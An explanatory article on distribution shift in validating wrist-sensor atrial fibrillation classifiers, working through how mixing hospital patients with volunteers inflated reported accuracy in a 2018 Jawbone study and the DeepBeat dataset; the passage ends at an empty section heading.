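# Distribution shift between clinical patients and volunteers when validating medical AI on sensor data

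## Sensor classifiers, the people they are tested on, and how accuracy is measured

A medical sensor classifier is a program that uses a signal recorded from the body, such as the pulse at the wrist, to estimate whether the wearer has a particular disease. Developers test it on recordings from people whose diagnosis is known or presumed. Often, those with the disease are patients recorded in hospital (a clinical cohort), while most of those without it are volunteers recorded elsewhere (a volunteer cohort). Besides diagnosis, the two groups usually differ in age, general health, posture, wakefulness and equipment, and a classifier can score well by detecting any of these differences. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the data used to develop and test a classifier and the data it processes in use. Mixing patients with volunteers produces a form of this shift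 that is easy to miss.

Atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, is a good disease for studying the problem. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 33 million people worldwide have a diagnosis. Others have AF without knowing it, and *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of patients without symptoms at 25 to 35%. Paroxysmal AF comes and goes in episodes that end by themselves within seven days. A routine check-up can easily miss these episodes, but a watch worn day and night might detect them.

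### From pulse to label

Most smartwatches measure the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp shines red, green or infrared light into the skin, and a detector measures how much of it comes back (or, in a fingertip clip, how much passes through). Each heartbeat pushes blood into the tissue and changes how much light reaches the detector, so the recording is a series of waves, one per beat. The time from one wave to the next is the inter-beat interval.

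A clinician diagnoses AF from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In AF, the ECG shows a highly irregular rhythm and a fine ripple of f waves in place of the P wave that normally precedes each beat. Both waves come from the atria, the heart's upper chambers, and PPG barely registers atrial activity. Harris and colleagues conclude that the irregular rhythm is the only sign a clinician could interpret in a PPG trace.

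The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how irregular the intervals between heartbeats are. In an invented example of sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, five intervals are 0.82, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.80 seconds. Their mean is 0.82 and their standard deviation 0.014, so the coefficient is a little under 2%. Five intervals in AF might be 0.62, 0.91, 0.55, 0.78 and 0.64 seconds, which gives a coefficient of about 18%. The order of the intervals is also informative. In the AF series, each of the three middle intervals is longer or shorter than both its neighbours, while in the sinus series only one is. Other disturbances, such as premature beats, also make the pulse irregular and cause false alarms.

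Some classifiers use a few such features. Others are neural networks that learn their own features from the raw signal. In both cases, developers cut the recording into windows, which ranged from 5 seconds to half an hour in the studies that Ding and colleagues reviewed. The classifier returns a probability of AF for each window, and a threshold turns that probability into a label. *End-to-end Deep Learning from Raw Sensor Data* (Gotlibovych, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a network for a wrist device that produced a new probability every 0.8 seconds, based on the signal up to that moment, and evaluates it at a threshold of 0.5.

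### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 people wear a watch, an ECG finds AF in 20 of them, and the classifier flags 22.

| | AF on the ECG | No AF on the ECG | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 76 of 80, or 95%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 18 of 22, or 82%.

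The PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. AF affects roughly 1 to 2% of the general population. At 2%, a group of 1,000 people contains 20 cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the classifier would flag 18 of them and 49 people without AF, so the PPV would fall to 27%.

Lowering the threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms. The AUC, also called the C statistic, summarises performance over all thresholds. Pairing each of the 20 people with AF with each of the 80 without gives 1,600 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the person with AF has the higher score. An AUC of 0.95 therefore means that 1,520 pairs are in the right order; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC uses only the order of the scores, it is no evidence that 40 in 100 people given a probability of 0.4 have the disease. *A Unified Framework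 on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) discusses this separate property as calibration. The AUC also depends on who the 80 people without AF are. If they are replaced with people who are very easy to tell from patients, the AUC rises although the classifier is unchanged, which is one example of a spectrum effect.

Reported accuracy can depend heavily on whether a study counts people or windows of sensor data, and on which windows it includes. Many studies count windows. An eight-hour night holds 960 windows of 30 seconds, so a specificity of 99% per window still means nine or ten false flags a night for a healthy sleeper. Movement distorts PPG signals, so many systems discard windows that look noisy. Eerikäinen, Bonomi and colleagues (2020), in *Atrial fibrillation monitoring with wrist-worn photoplethysmography-based wearables*, cite a system whose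 sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 97.2% when its developers analysed only the cleanest 50% of the recordings instead of 89.2% of them.

### Where the true answers come from

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing whether each person actually has the condition. The method a study uses to determine this is called the reference standard. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, describes the usual design, in which the same patients undergo both the test and the reference standard and the researchers compare the results. For AF, the reference standard is the ECG. No guidelines exist for reading arrhythmias from a PPG trace, so labelling PPG properly means recording an ECG at the same time and having an expert review the ECG.

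That is slow and expensive, so public datasets often use less rigorous labels. DeepBeat, a collection of more than 3.3 million 25-second wrist recordings from 167 people, takes its AF labels from the patients' history. Harris and colleagues point out that such a label does not establish that AF was present during the labelled window.

Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the classifier's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to monitor performance during training, mainly to detect overfitting, where the classifier fits accidents of the training data. They keep the test set for the final score. "Validating" a medical device, however, usually means the final test or a further test on separately collected data. All windows from one person should go into the same part, because they resemble one another and testing on someone whose data was used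 in training would give the classifier an unfair advantage. Gotlibovych and colleagues split their data by person for this reason. But if both the training set and the test set contain hospital patients with AF and volunteers without it, any differences between hospital and home recordings appear in both sets, and splitting by person does not remove them.

### Why developers combine patients and volunteers

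Fitting watches and ECG recorders to a large number of ordinary people would address that risk, but it would capture very little AF. The TriggersAF dataset, from Vilnius University Hospital, covers 133 patients with diagnosed paroxysmal AF, each recorded for about a week. Only 45 of them had any AF during the recording. The other 88 contributed about 600 days of ECG and PPG without an episode, and the yield would be far lower in an unselected population.

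Cardioversion, which uses an electric shock or drugs to return a heart in AF to sinus rhythm, avoids the wait. A patient who comes in for it is in AF at a known time, already has an ECG attached, and, if the treatment works, is in sinus rhythm soon afterwards. The 29 cardioversion patients in the training data of Gotlibovych and colleagues supplied 30 hours of AF and 15 hours of sinus rhythm. Another advantage is that both rhythms come from the same person, wearing the same sensor in the same hospital. Several of the wrist studies that Eerikäinen and colleagues reviewed recorded patients before and after the procedure.

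Cardioversion cannot easily supply a large amount of normal rhythm. Developers use volunteers to get it, because a screening device will spend nearly all its time monitoring people who are not in AF, and too many false alarms would make it unusable. In the same 2018 training data, 13 volunteers contributed 100 hours, nearly eight hours each and more than twice the total from the 29 patients. The volunteers wore the device while asleep, whereas the patients were awake. The developers had no ECG for the volunteers' nights and assumed that people with no known arrhythmia were in sinus rhythm throughout. That was probably right for most nights, but it means the two cohorts had different reference standards as well as different recording conditions.

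### Distribution shift, with cohort and activity included

In the usual notation X is the signal, or the features computed from it, and Y is the true label, here AF or no AF. A dataset has a joint distribution P(X, Y), meaning how often each combination of signal and label occurs. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, define dataset shift as a difference in that joint distribution between training and test data; the same definition serves for a difference between test data and real use. Since

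P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X),

where P(Y | X) is the probability of the label given the signal, there are several places where the difference can sit.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model developed on adults and evaluated on children. For an AF detector, the children's pulses would be faster than those in the training data.

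A change in P(Y), or prior probability shift, means that the disease is more or less common. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested a model on data from three sources with very different malignant shares: 36 of 78, 27 of 103 and 447 of 449.

A change in P(Y | X), or concept shift, means that the same input no longer indicates the same diagnosis. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because it was raising spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a high temperature was weaker evidence of sepsis than before.

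Older definitions treat these as mutually exclusive, so covariate shift, for example, requires P(Y | X) to stay fixed. Wan and colleagues drop this requirement because real datasets often shift in more than one way at once. Their convention is more useful for combined cohorts, where recruitment depends on both diagnosis and circumstances. People with AF enter as patients in hospital, while those without it enter as volunteers at home.

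To describe that kind of recruitment X and Y are not enough. Let C stand for the cohort a person belongs to, with everything that comes along with it (age, drugs, sensor, room), and S for the activity state, what the wearer is doing during the recording. The signals that a study collects from people with AF are then an average over activity states:

P(X | Y = AF) = Σₛ P(X | Y = AF, S = s) P(S = s | Y = AF).

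The same equation holds for people without AF, with their own weights. In daily life the weights for the two groups are fairly close, since people with AF also sleep, walk and sit at desks. If all the AF recordings in a dataset come from awake patients and most of the sinus rhythm recordings come from sleeping volunteers, the weights are almost opposite, and the two sets of signals would differ even if AF had no effect on the pulse. The same argument applies if cohort replaces activity state in the equation.

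### Two problems that look alike

People who criticise a study for testing on "unrepresentative" data may have either of two faults in mind.

A test set may differ from the intended-use population, meaning the people, settings and activities the classifier is meant for. One example is MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG, which holds more than six million fingertip recordings from over 6,000 intensive care patients. Its recordings of AF and of other rhythms all come from intensive care, so a classifier cannot score higher by recognising the setting. But many of these patients have pacemakers or are on heart drugs, intravenous fluids or ventilators, and Harris and colleagues advise against using models trained on them to detect AF in healthy people. A score on this dataset could be sound for intensive care and still poorly predict how well the classifier would work on a watch.

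The cases in a test set may also differ from the non-cases in more than the disease. DeepBeat has this problem in addition to its loose labels, because its developers gathered the non-AF cohort separately, during exercise testing. With such a mismatch, the score may not be accurate even for the people who took part.

A study can match the overall mix of the intended-use population and still compare cases with non-cases unfairly. Suppose 2% of its windows are AF and a third come from sleep, as in that population, but every AF window comes from someone awake. P(Y) and P(S) then match the population, but P(S | Y) does not. A classifier that treated sleep as proof of sinus rhythm would lose no accuracy in the test, but in use it would miss every AF episode during sleep. This is strictly a distribution shift, because the joint distribution is wrong, but comparing the study with the population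 one variable at a time would not reveal it. Some differences between cases and non-cases also exist in ordinary life. People with AF tend to be older, for example, and age is a legitimate clue to that extent. A difference does harm when it is wider in the study than in the intended-use population, or when it does not exist in that population.

Diagnostic research classes a mismatch with the intended population as a problem of "applicability" and a flawed comparison as a "risk of bias". The University of Bristol lists both in its account of QUADAS-3, the February 2026 edition of a checklist for appraising accuracy studies. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer* (2026), a review that used the previous edition, judged applicability against the adults without symptoms who would undergo screening. Under risk of bias, it marked down 8 of 17 studies for how they selected participants, almost always because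 they compared established cancer patients with healthy volunteers. One study recruited its volunteers from hospital staff attending an occupational health check.

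## The 2018 study that compared awake patients with sleeping volunteers

Gotlibovych and colleagues presented their AF detector at a deep learning workshop in London in 2018. Their data included recordings from the 29 cardioversion patients and 13 sleeping volunteers described in the previous section. Seven of the nine authors worked for Jawbone Health, which was developing a wrist-worn tracker. The other two worked at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where cardiologists performed the cardioversions. The team reported an AUC of 0.9999 and wrote in the abstract that large-scale screening for AF was now "within imminent reach". Their paper lists the hours of recording from each group, so readers can calculate how much of that score could have come from the choice of recordings.

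### The device and the network

The device was a prototype fitness tracker that sampled the PPG signal 20 times a second. Earlier work, including a study with the Apple Watch, had looked for AF in heart rate readings. Gotlibovych and colleagues gave the raw signal to a neural network instead, because the height and shape of each pulse wave also change with the rhythm. The network's convolutional layers slide short filters along the signal to pick out patterns such as peaks. A recurrent long short-term memory (LSTM) layer carries information forward from earlier in the recording, and a final layer turns the result into a probability of AF. The network has only about 10,000 adjustable parameters.

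A network that works on the raw signal can use any difference between recordings that correlates with the label, even one unrelated to rhythm. The developers' training method removed some of these differences. They randomly rescaled and shifted the signals and added noise to imitate variation in skin tone and lighting, and the network's first layer learned to filter out the constant part of the signal. The network therefore probably did not rely on a signal's overall brightness or strength. But pulse rate and the shape of individual waves remain after these steps, and both can differ between a sleeping volunteer and a hospital patient.

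Eerikäinen and colleagues describe the network as also using accelerometer data, which would have made sleep very easy to recognise. But Gotlibovych and colleagues describe PPG as their network's only input.

### Who supplied which hours

The team collected about 180 hours of signal, or roughly a million heartbeats.

| | People | AF | Sinus rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: cardioversion patients | 29 | 30 h | 15 h |
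| Training: sleeping volunteers | 13 | none | 100 h |
| Test: cardioversion patients | 7 | 6 h | 3 h |
| Test: sleeping volunteers | 4 | none | 25 h |

All the AF data came from patients. Of the 28 hours of sinus rhythm in the test set, 25 came from sleeping volunteers, who supplied about six hours each. The seven patients supplied the other three hours, an average of 26 minutes each.

The patients were 37 to 85 years old, and 71% were male and 77% were white. The paper doesn't give the volunteers' ages.

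Gotlibovych and colleagues label the patients "awake" in their data table, but the text explains that doctors performed cardioversion under conscious sedation, which limited the patients' movement as well as their discomfort. Both descriptions can be right if sedation covered only part of each recording. That seems likely, since the test patients wore the device for well over an hour on average and the shock takes only a moment. But sedation would then be correlated with rhythm, because most of the AF would come from people waiting for the procedure and much of the sinus rhythm from people recovering from it, some of them still drowsy.

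The team labelled the patients' recordings by inferring the rhythm before and after the shock from ECGs that cardiologists had reviewed. The ECGs were intermittent, so some of the training labels may be wrong. The team left out stretches that experts had labelled as other arrhythmias, so the network only had to separate AF from sinus rhythm. They also excluded one test patient whose AF kept coming back after the shock at times when there was too little ECG data to confirm it.

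Gotlibovych and colleagues made the test harder by keeping all the noisy signal. But sleeping volunteers and sedated patients do not move much, so their recordings probably contained less noise than recordings from an ordinary day would.

### A specificity made mostly of sleep

At a threshold of 0.5, the network had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 99.8%. Over six hours of AF and 28 hours of sinus rhythm, that comes to about 20 seconds of missed AF and a little over three minutes of false alarms. The wrist studies that Eerikäinen and colleagues reviewed had a median sensitivity of 96.2% and a median specificity of 97.7%.

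Because false alarms matter so much in screening, Gotlibovych and colleagues calculated a separate false positive rate for the sleeping volunteers, which was 0.0016. They gave no such figure for the patients in sinus rhythm, but anyone can recover it approximately, because specificity on a mixed test set is a weighted average. If the recordings without the disease come from several groups, then

Sp = w₁Sp₁ + w₂Sp₂ + …,

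where Sp₁ is the specificity within the first group and w₁ is that group's share of all the recording time without the disease. The weights add up to 1. The false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity, averages in the same way. In this test set the volunteers have a weight of 25/28, or 89%, and the patients a weight of 3/28, or 11%. The overall false positive rate was 0.002, so the rate in the patients' sinus rhythm was

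(0.002 × 28 − 0.0016 × 25) / 3 = 0.0053,

or about 0.5%. That is one minute of false alarms in three hours.

The result is sensitive to rounding because it depends on a small difference between two rounded numbers. An overall rate reported as 0.002 could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025, and the volunteers' rate anywhere from 0.00155 to 0.00165. The patients' rate could therefore be as low as 0.03% or as high as 1%. (The abstract gives both error rates as "below" 0.002; if that is literally true, the upper limit is about 0.6%.) So the published figures are consistent with the network raising false alarms three times as often in patients as in sleepers, or less often in patients than in sleepers.

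A follow-up study that again used Jawbone trackers, *Atrial fibrillation detection from raw photoplethysmography waveforms* (2020), gives an idea of how much the weights can matter. It had no volunteers. All 51 participants were cardioversion patients with persistent AF, and the researchers randomly assigned 40 of them to training and 11 to testing. The network that used the raw signal had a sensitivity of 0.985 and a specificity of 0.880, which is a false positive rate of 12%. Suppose the researchers had added sleeping volunteers in the same proportion as in 2018, and that the network had done as well on them as the 2018 network did. The specificity would have been

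(25 × 0.9984 + 3 × 0.880) / 28 = 0.986.

A false positive rate of 12% would have become 1.4%, with no change in the network or in its errors on patients.

### A detector that only recognises sleep

Because of the mix of recordings in the 2018 test set, a device that could not detect AF at all would also have scored well. An example is a perfect sleep detector that uses no information about rhythm and reports "no AF" whenever the wearer is asleep and "AF" whenever the wearer is awake. This example counts the cardioversion patients as awake, as the table of data does.

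All six hours of AF came from patients, so the sleep detector flags all of them and its sensitivity is 1. It leaves the 25 hours of volunteers' sleep unflagged and wrongly flags the patients' three hours of sinus rhythm, so its specificity is 25/28, or 0.89. To find the AUC, pair every moment of AF with every moment of sinus rhythm. In 25/28 of the pairs the sinus rhythm comes from a sleeper, and the detector puts the pair in the right order. In the remaining 3/28 both people are awake and have the same score, and the usual convention counts a tie as half. The AUC is therefore

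25/28 + ½ × 3/28 = 0.946.

An AUC of about 0.95 would not have looked unusual in the literature. *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection: a review* (Pereira, Tran and colleagues, 2020) lists the same AUC for a 2017 wrist detector that did analyse the pulse, in 45 hospital patients with AF and 53 with other rhythms. Separating those two groups is much harder than separating waking patients from sleeping volunteers.

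The actual network scored well above 0.946, so it cannot have been only a sleep detector. Such a detector would have flagged all three hours of the patients' sinus rhythm, while the network flagged two minutes at most. But the network could still have classified all sleep as sinus rhythm, as in the example at the end of the previous section, and used the heart rhythm only for people who were awake. The training data would have favored this strategy, because 100 of the 115 hours of sinus rhythm came from sleepers and none of the AF did.

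The sensitivity of 0.999 is no evidence against the mixed strategy. Sensitivity is also a weighted average over groups of cases, and AF during sleep has zero weight because the study recorded none. This gap matters for a wrist device because the signal is cleanest at night, when the device has its best chance of detecting an episode.

### The patients as their own controls

The study's best defence is the three hours of sinus rhythm from the patients themselves. The team split the data by person, so the network had never processed a signal from any of the seven test patients. Each patient supplied AF before the shock and sinus rhythm after it, so age, sex, skin tone, other illnesses, hospital and device cannot explain why the network's output changed. The false positive rate on this sinus rhythm was low, at 1% or less.

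However, three hours of data from at most seven people, all lying still, is little evidence for an error rate. The comparison also shares a weakness with every before-and-after recording of cardioversion. AF always comes first, so anything else that changes between the two halves of the session changes along with the rhythm. Patients are typically alert and perhaps anxious before the shock, but afterwards they are resting and have had a sedative and an electric shock.

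Sedation is the most worrying of these changes, because it could make the patients after the shock resemble the sleeping volunteers. Imaginary again, a drowsiness detector would report "no AF" for anyone who is asleep or sedated. If the patients were alert for all six hours of AF and drowsy for all three hours of sinus rhythm, this detector would get everything right without using the rhythm. The real recordings were surely less tidy, but the patients averaged only 26 minutes of sinus rhythm each, so much of it could have fallen within the recovery period.

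It is much more likely that the network mainly used the rhythm. In AF the pulse is highly irregular in almost every stretch of signal, whereas drowsiness has subtler effects, and a network would have to recognise it almost perfectly to make so few errors. Two details of the study also suggest that the network did not rely on the order of events. The developers trained it on short excerpts and gave the LSTM layer a random starting state for each one, so it had no direct way to learn how long a session had been running. They also spliced together stretches of different rhythms to make artificial recordings, in which the network could detect an isolated episode of AF once it had lasted 20 to 200 seconds, depending on the patient and the noise. An isolated episode follows sinus rhythm, whereas in cardioversion the AF comes first. But splicing does not remove the effects of sedation, because each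 piece still reflects the patient's state when it was recorded.

The 2020 follow-up complicates this favourable reading. Its false positive rate of 12% in cardioversion patients is more than twenty times the 0.5% implied by the 2018 figures, for the same kind of network and the same brand of device. This may be because the 11 test patients were harder cases than the earlier seven, or because the researchers chose a threshold that favoured sensitivity. The 100 hours of volunteers' sleep in the 2018 training data may also have helped the network recognise sinus rhythm, in which case using volunteers for training was a good decision, even though most of the test data came from them too. The later figure deserves more weight as an estimate of how often such a network raises a false alarm in a patient in sinus rhythm, because it comes from more people and did not have to be calculated from rounded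 numbers.

The follow-up also compared models that used heart rate with one that used the raw signal. The AUC was 0.717 for a model that used standard measures of heart rate variability, 0.954 for an LSTM network that used heart rate data, and 0.983 for the network that used the raw signal. The increase from 0.954 to 0.983 could come from changes that AF causes in the pulse wave, or from effects of sedation or recovery that show in the wave's shape but not in its timing. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the AF data came from before the shock and the sinus rhythm data from after it.

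A patient whose AF returns after the shock would help to separate the effects of AF and recovery, because the two would then occur together. The 2018 team had such a patient, but this was the one they had to exclude for lack of ECG. Later studies have dealt with parts of the problem. In *Accuracy of a Standalone Atrial Fibrillation Detection Algorithm*, researchers in Amsterdam took about five one-minute PPG measurements both before and after cardioversion, recorded an ECG alongside each set, and let the patients move as normal. The ECG improves the labels and the movement makes the recordings less still, but the order of events is the same. *Photoplethysmography in recent-onset atrial fibrillation* followed 90 patients whose AF had begun less than 48 hours earlier. They wore a PPG armband and an ambulatory ECG, so the researchers could check when the rhythm changed instead of inferring it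 from readings before and after.

### Volunteers without an ECG

The team assumed, without checking, that the volunteers had no AF during their nights of sleep. This is reasonable for four test volunteers, but the false positive rate is so low that even a brief episode would matter. The network flagged 0.16% of the volunteers' 25 hours of sleep, which is less than two and a half minutes. Eerikäinen and colleagues cite a study of 120 people free from arrhythmia in which 21% had irregularities attributable to AF, adding up to less than 0.2% of the monitoring time. Without an ECG, nobody can tell whether the flagged minutes were false alarms or short episodes of AF that the network correctly found. If a volunteer had AF and the network missed it, the team would have counted the miss as a correct result.

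### The authors' caveat and the later reviews

Gotlibovych and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation in their conclusion: they had measured performance only in hospital or during sleep, and the effects of motion and different demographics remained to be seen. The omission of motion is especially serious for AF because, as Pereira and colleagues explain, motion also makes the intervals between pulses irregular. It can therefore make sinus rhythm look like AF, and AF look like sinus rhythm.

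Other researchers raised a similar objection within months. *Ambulatory Atrial Fibrillation Monitoring Using Wearable PPG with Deep Learning* (2018) lists the Jawbone work among studies whose recordings came from controlled environments, often inside a hospital, or lasted only a few minutes. "Controlled environment" fits the patients, but it fits the volunteers less well because they slept outside the hospital for hours at a time. Still, recording from the wrist during sleep is also fairly controlled.

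Later papers repeated the headline figures more widely than the caveat. Eerikäinen and colleagues give the sensitivity and specificity as close to 100%, with the two numbers swapped. In a table in their review, Pereira and colleagues note that the sinus rhythm came from people who were asleep. But they describe the test set as seven people with AF and four with normal rhythm, which leaves out the three hours of sinus rhythm from the patients. Those hours were the only part of the test in which the network had to tell the two rhythms apart in the same person, so a reader who relied on the table would think the test only compared sick people with healthy sleepers.

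## How a classifier can learn the cohort instead of the disease

The most useful part of the 2018 test was the three hours of sinus rhythm from the cardioversion patients, because the AF recordings also came from patients, so recognizing a patient was not enough to tell the two rhythms apart. DeepBeat, a public collection of wrist recordings, seems to lack even that small overlap. Torres-Soto and Ashley (2020), in *Multi-task deep learning for cardiac rhythm detection in wearable devices*, built it mainly from two groups of people at Stanford's hospital. All 107 people in the cardioversion group had AF, and none of the 41 people who came for an exercise stress test did. With data like these, a classifier can do well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the study's data but is not a sign of the disease. Here, any feature that distinguishes resting patients from exercising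 ones would work.

### From recruitment to score

A person's cohort affects the recording in many ways. DeepBeat's cardioversion patients had a mean age of 68 and wore the watch before and after a hospital procedure, while the stress-test group had a mean age of 56 and exercised. People with AF often take drugs that slow the heart, and staff in two departments may fit a watch differently. Torres-Soto and Ashley also added recordings of healthy people from a 2015 signal-processing competition, made with a different wristband at a slightly different sampling rate.

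These circumstances leave traces in the signal. *BayesBeat* (Das, Shanto and colleagues, 2020) lists movement, skin tone and strap tightness among the sources of noise in PPG. The shape of the pulse wave also changes with age as the arteries stiffen. Harris and colleagues tested how well a classifier could recover personal characteristics from PPG alone. The best method for sex was right 71% of the time. The best methods for skin tone matched the recorded category on a six-point scale in 55% of cases and came within one step of it in 96%. Neither characteristic is a sign of AF, but if the AF group contains more men, as DeepBeat's did, a network trained to detect AF can use any trace of sex in the signal.

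How much these traces help depends on how closely the cohort predicts the label. With C for the cohort, as before, the probability of AF given the signal is

P(AF | X) = Σ_c P(AF | X, C = c) P(C = c | X).

In DeepBeat's two Stanford groups, P(AF | X, C = c) is 1 for the cardioversion group and 0 for the stress-test group, whatever the signal looks like. The sum therefore reduces to

P(AF | X) = P(C = cardioversion | X).

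For these data, detecting AF and recognising the cohort are the same task.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a penalty, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose the rhythm alone indicates the right label in 90% of windows, because movement has spoiled some of the pulses, while traces of the cohort indicate it in 97%. The lowest average penalty a network could reach is about 0.33 using the rhythm and 0.13 using the cohort. Training does not take into account which feature is medically relevant, so it will favour the cohort or a mixture of the two. Movement strengthens this tendency because it can hide the rhythm and is also good evidence that the wearer was exercising.

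If the developers draw the test set from the same two groups, the cohort predicts the label there too. A network that relied on the cohort would again be right 97% of the time, even on people it had never processed, and its score would look the same as that of a network that detected AF. The imaginary sleep detector in the previous section reached an AUC of 0.946 this way.

### DeepBeat's headline results

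Torres-Soto and Ashley first trained part of their network, also called DeepBeat, to remove noise from about a million simulated signals. They then trained the whole network on the real recordings to detect AF and rate signal quality in each 25-second window. On the test set, the network had a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.96. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, so it is high only if both are high. A version trained without the simulated signals or the quality task had an F1 score of 0.54, and adding only the quality task raised this to 0.71.

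The quality task can legitimately help by letting the system set aside windows that are too noisy to classify. But it could also strengthen a shortcut, because it trains the network to measure signal quality, which is a clue to the label in this dataset. Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis*, found that high-quality windows were more common among those labelled AF than among the rest.

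Torres-Soto and Ashley also mapped which parts of the signal most influenced the network's output. They found stark differences between AF and non-AF windows in the upslope of the pulse waves, and inferred that it was informative about AF. The upslope is part of the shape of each wave, not the spacing between waves. AF affects the shape, but so do age and exercise, and the maps cannot separate these causes. In their plot of the network's internal features, AF and non-AF windows form clearly separate clusters, but these could equally be the two cohorts.

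The developers recorded the cardioversion patients for about 20 minutes before the procedure and 20 minutes after it. Patients whose treatment worked could therefore have supplied both AF and sinus rhythm, which might have broken the link between cohort and label. Torres-Soto and Ashley write that they took each window's rhythm label from its source dataset and timestamp, which might mean that they used the later recordings as sinus rhythm examples. But Moulaeifard and colleagues, who worked with the released data, report that the cardioversion group supplied only AF windows, and that labels were assigned by patient rather than by window.

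### Testing the network on other people

Torres-Soto and Ashley tested their network on two further groups. One was a public set of fingertip recordings from 42 people under anaesthesia, none of them in AF, and the network raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a network that had learned to recognise cardioversion patients instead of AF might also have raised none. The test also could not measure sensitivity, because none of the recordings contained AF.

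The other test is much more informative. Fifteen people with paroxysmal AF wore a different make of watch and an ECG patch during about a week of ordinary life. Two cardiologists reviewed the ECG, and a third settled any disagreements. All 15 people had the same diagnosis and equipment, so recognising cardioversion patients would not have helped the network. Four had AF while wearing the watch, for a total of 929 windows, or about six and a half hours. The network flagged 925 of these windows, and its false positive rate in the other 11 people was below 0.007.

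Torres-Soto and Ashley report the sensitivity as 0.98, but 925 out of 929 is 0.996. The likely reason is that their tables give averages across individuals. For example, if all four misses came from one person with only 50 windows of AF, that person's sensitivity would be 0.92 and the unweighted average over the four people would be 0.98. They call their averages "weighted", but weighting each person by the number of AF windows would give 0.996 again, so they must have used other weights. The discrepancy is harmless in itself, since the reported figure is the lower one.

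The small number of people matters more, because neighbouring windows from one person are similar, so 929 windows from four people amount to far fewer than 929 independent tests. A detector that worked for only half of all people with AF would still have a 1 in 16 chance of working for all four. The test also included only windows of excellent signal quality, and it compared AF in four people against normal rhythm in 11 others, although the four could have served as their own controls. This is still the study's best evidence that the network detects AF and not just the cohort, but people outside the project can't easily check it because the recordings are not public.

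### New splits of the same recordings

Das and colleagues ran the DeepBeat network on all three parts of the original dataset and found that it performed far better on the test set than on the training data.

| | People | Windows | Labelled AF | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 137 | 2,799,784 | 45% | 0.74 |
| Validation | 16 | 518,782 | 9% | 0.69 |
| Test | 22 | 17,617 | 24% | 0.96 |

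A classifier normally does at least as well on its training data as on new data, so a higher score on the test set suggests that the test set was unusually easy. The test set also held only about 0.5% of the windows, and the share of AF differed widely between the three parts of the data. Many windows overlapped, so some stretches of signal counted several times in the test. Removing the overlaps reduces the 3.3 million windows to about 155,000.

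Das and colleagues redistributed the people so that AF made up 37 to 39% of each set, removed the overlaps from the validation and test sets, and retrained the DeepBeat network. On the new test set, the network had an F1 score of 0.65, an AUC of 0.774, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.57. When they scored only the windows rated excellent, the AUC rose to 0.841 but the F1 score fell to 0.58.

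Moulaeifard and colleagues (revised March 2026) made another split with similar shares of AF in each part and compared 15 models on it. Their results table lists the best AUC as 0.85, shared by six models, but the text gives it as 0.87. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the best of these models had a specificity of about 0.75. The non-AF part of this test is fragile because all 9,580 non-AF windows came from five people.

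The original split does not explain the whole difference between 0.96 and these later scores. Moulaeifard and colleagues also trained one of their networks on the original split, and its F1 score was 0.69, the same as that type of network achieved on the new split. They did not use simulated signals for training, and they kept windows of every quality. Das and colleagues made a more direct comparison by retraining the original network, including its training on simulated signals, and its score still fell sharply.

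Neither new split changed who was in the dataset. The AF windows still came from people having a cardioversion, and nearly all the others came from people who were exercising or healthy. The AUC of 0.85 is a fairer estimate of performance on new members of the same cohorts, but it could still partly measure how well a network tells those cohorts apart. Moulaeifard and colleagues write that they "cannot conclusively attribute the observed changes solely to AF". They call for confirmation on independent datasets before anyone draws conclusions about AF detection from these results.

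Das and colleagues had already tested the networks trained on their new split, without further training, on fingertip recordings from 35 intensive care patients, 19 with AF and 16 without. Human experts had labelled the rhythm from simultaneous ECGs.

| Network | AUC on DeepBeat, new split | AUC in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| BayesBeat | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| DeepBeat | 0.774 | 0.81 |
| ResNeXt, an earlier design | 0.806 | 0.711 |

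All 35 patients were in intensive care, so a network could not have done well just by separating resting patients from exercising ones. An AUC of 0.911 is strong evidence that BayesBeat, the network designed by Das and colleagues, had learned something about AF despite the flaws in its training data. It probably did better here than on DeepBeat because the signals were cleaner and the labels were better. But ResNeXt, which had the highest AUC of the three on DeepBeat, had the lowest in intensive care. It may have relied more on features specific to DeepBeat's cohorts, though it could also have been worse at adapting to a different sensor. The AUCs on DeepBeat differed by only 0.03, which did not predict the gap of 0.2 in intensive care.

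### Why did irregular rhythm predict almost nothing?

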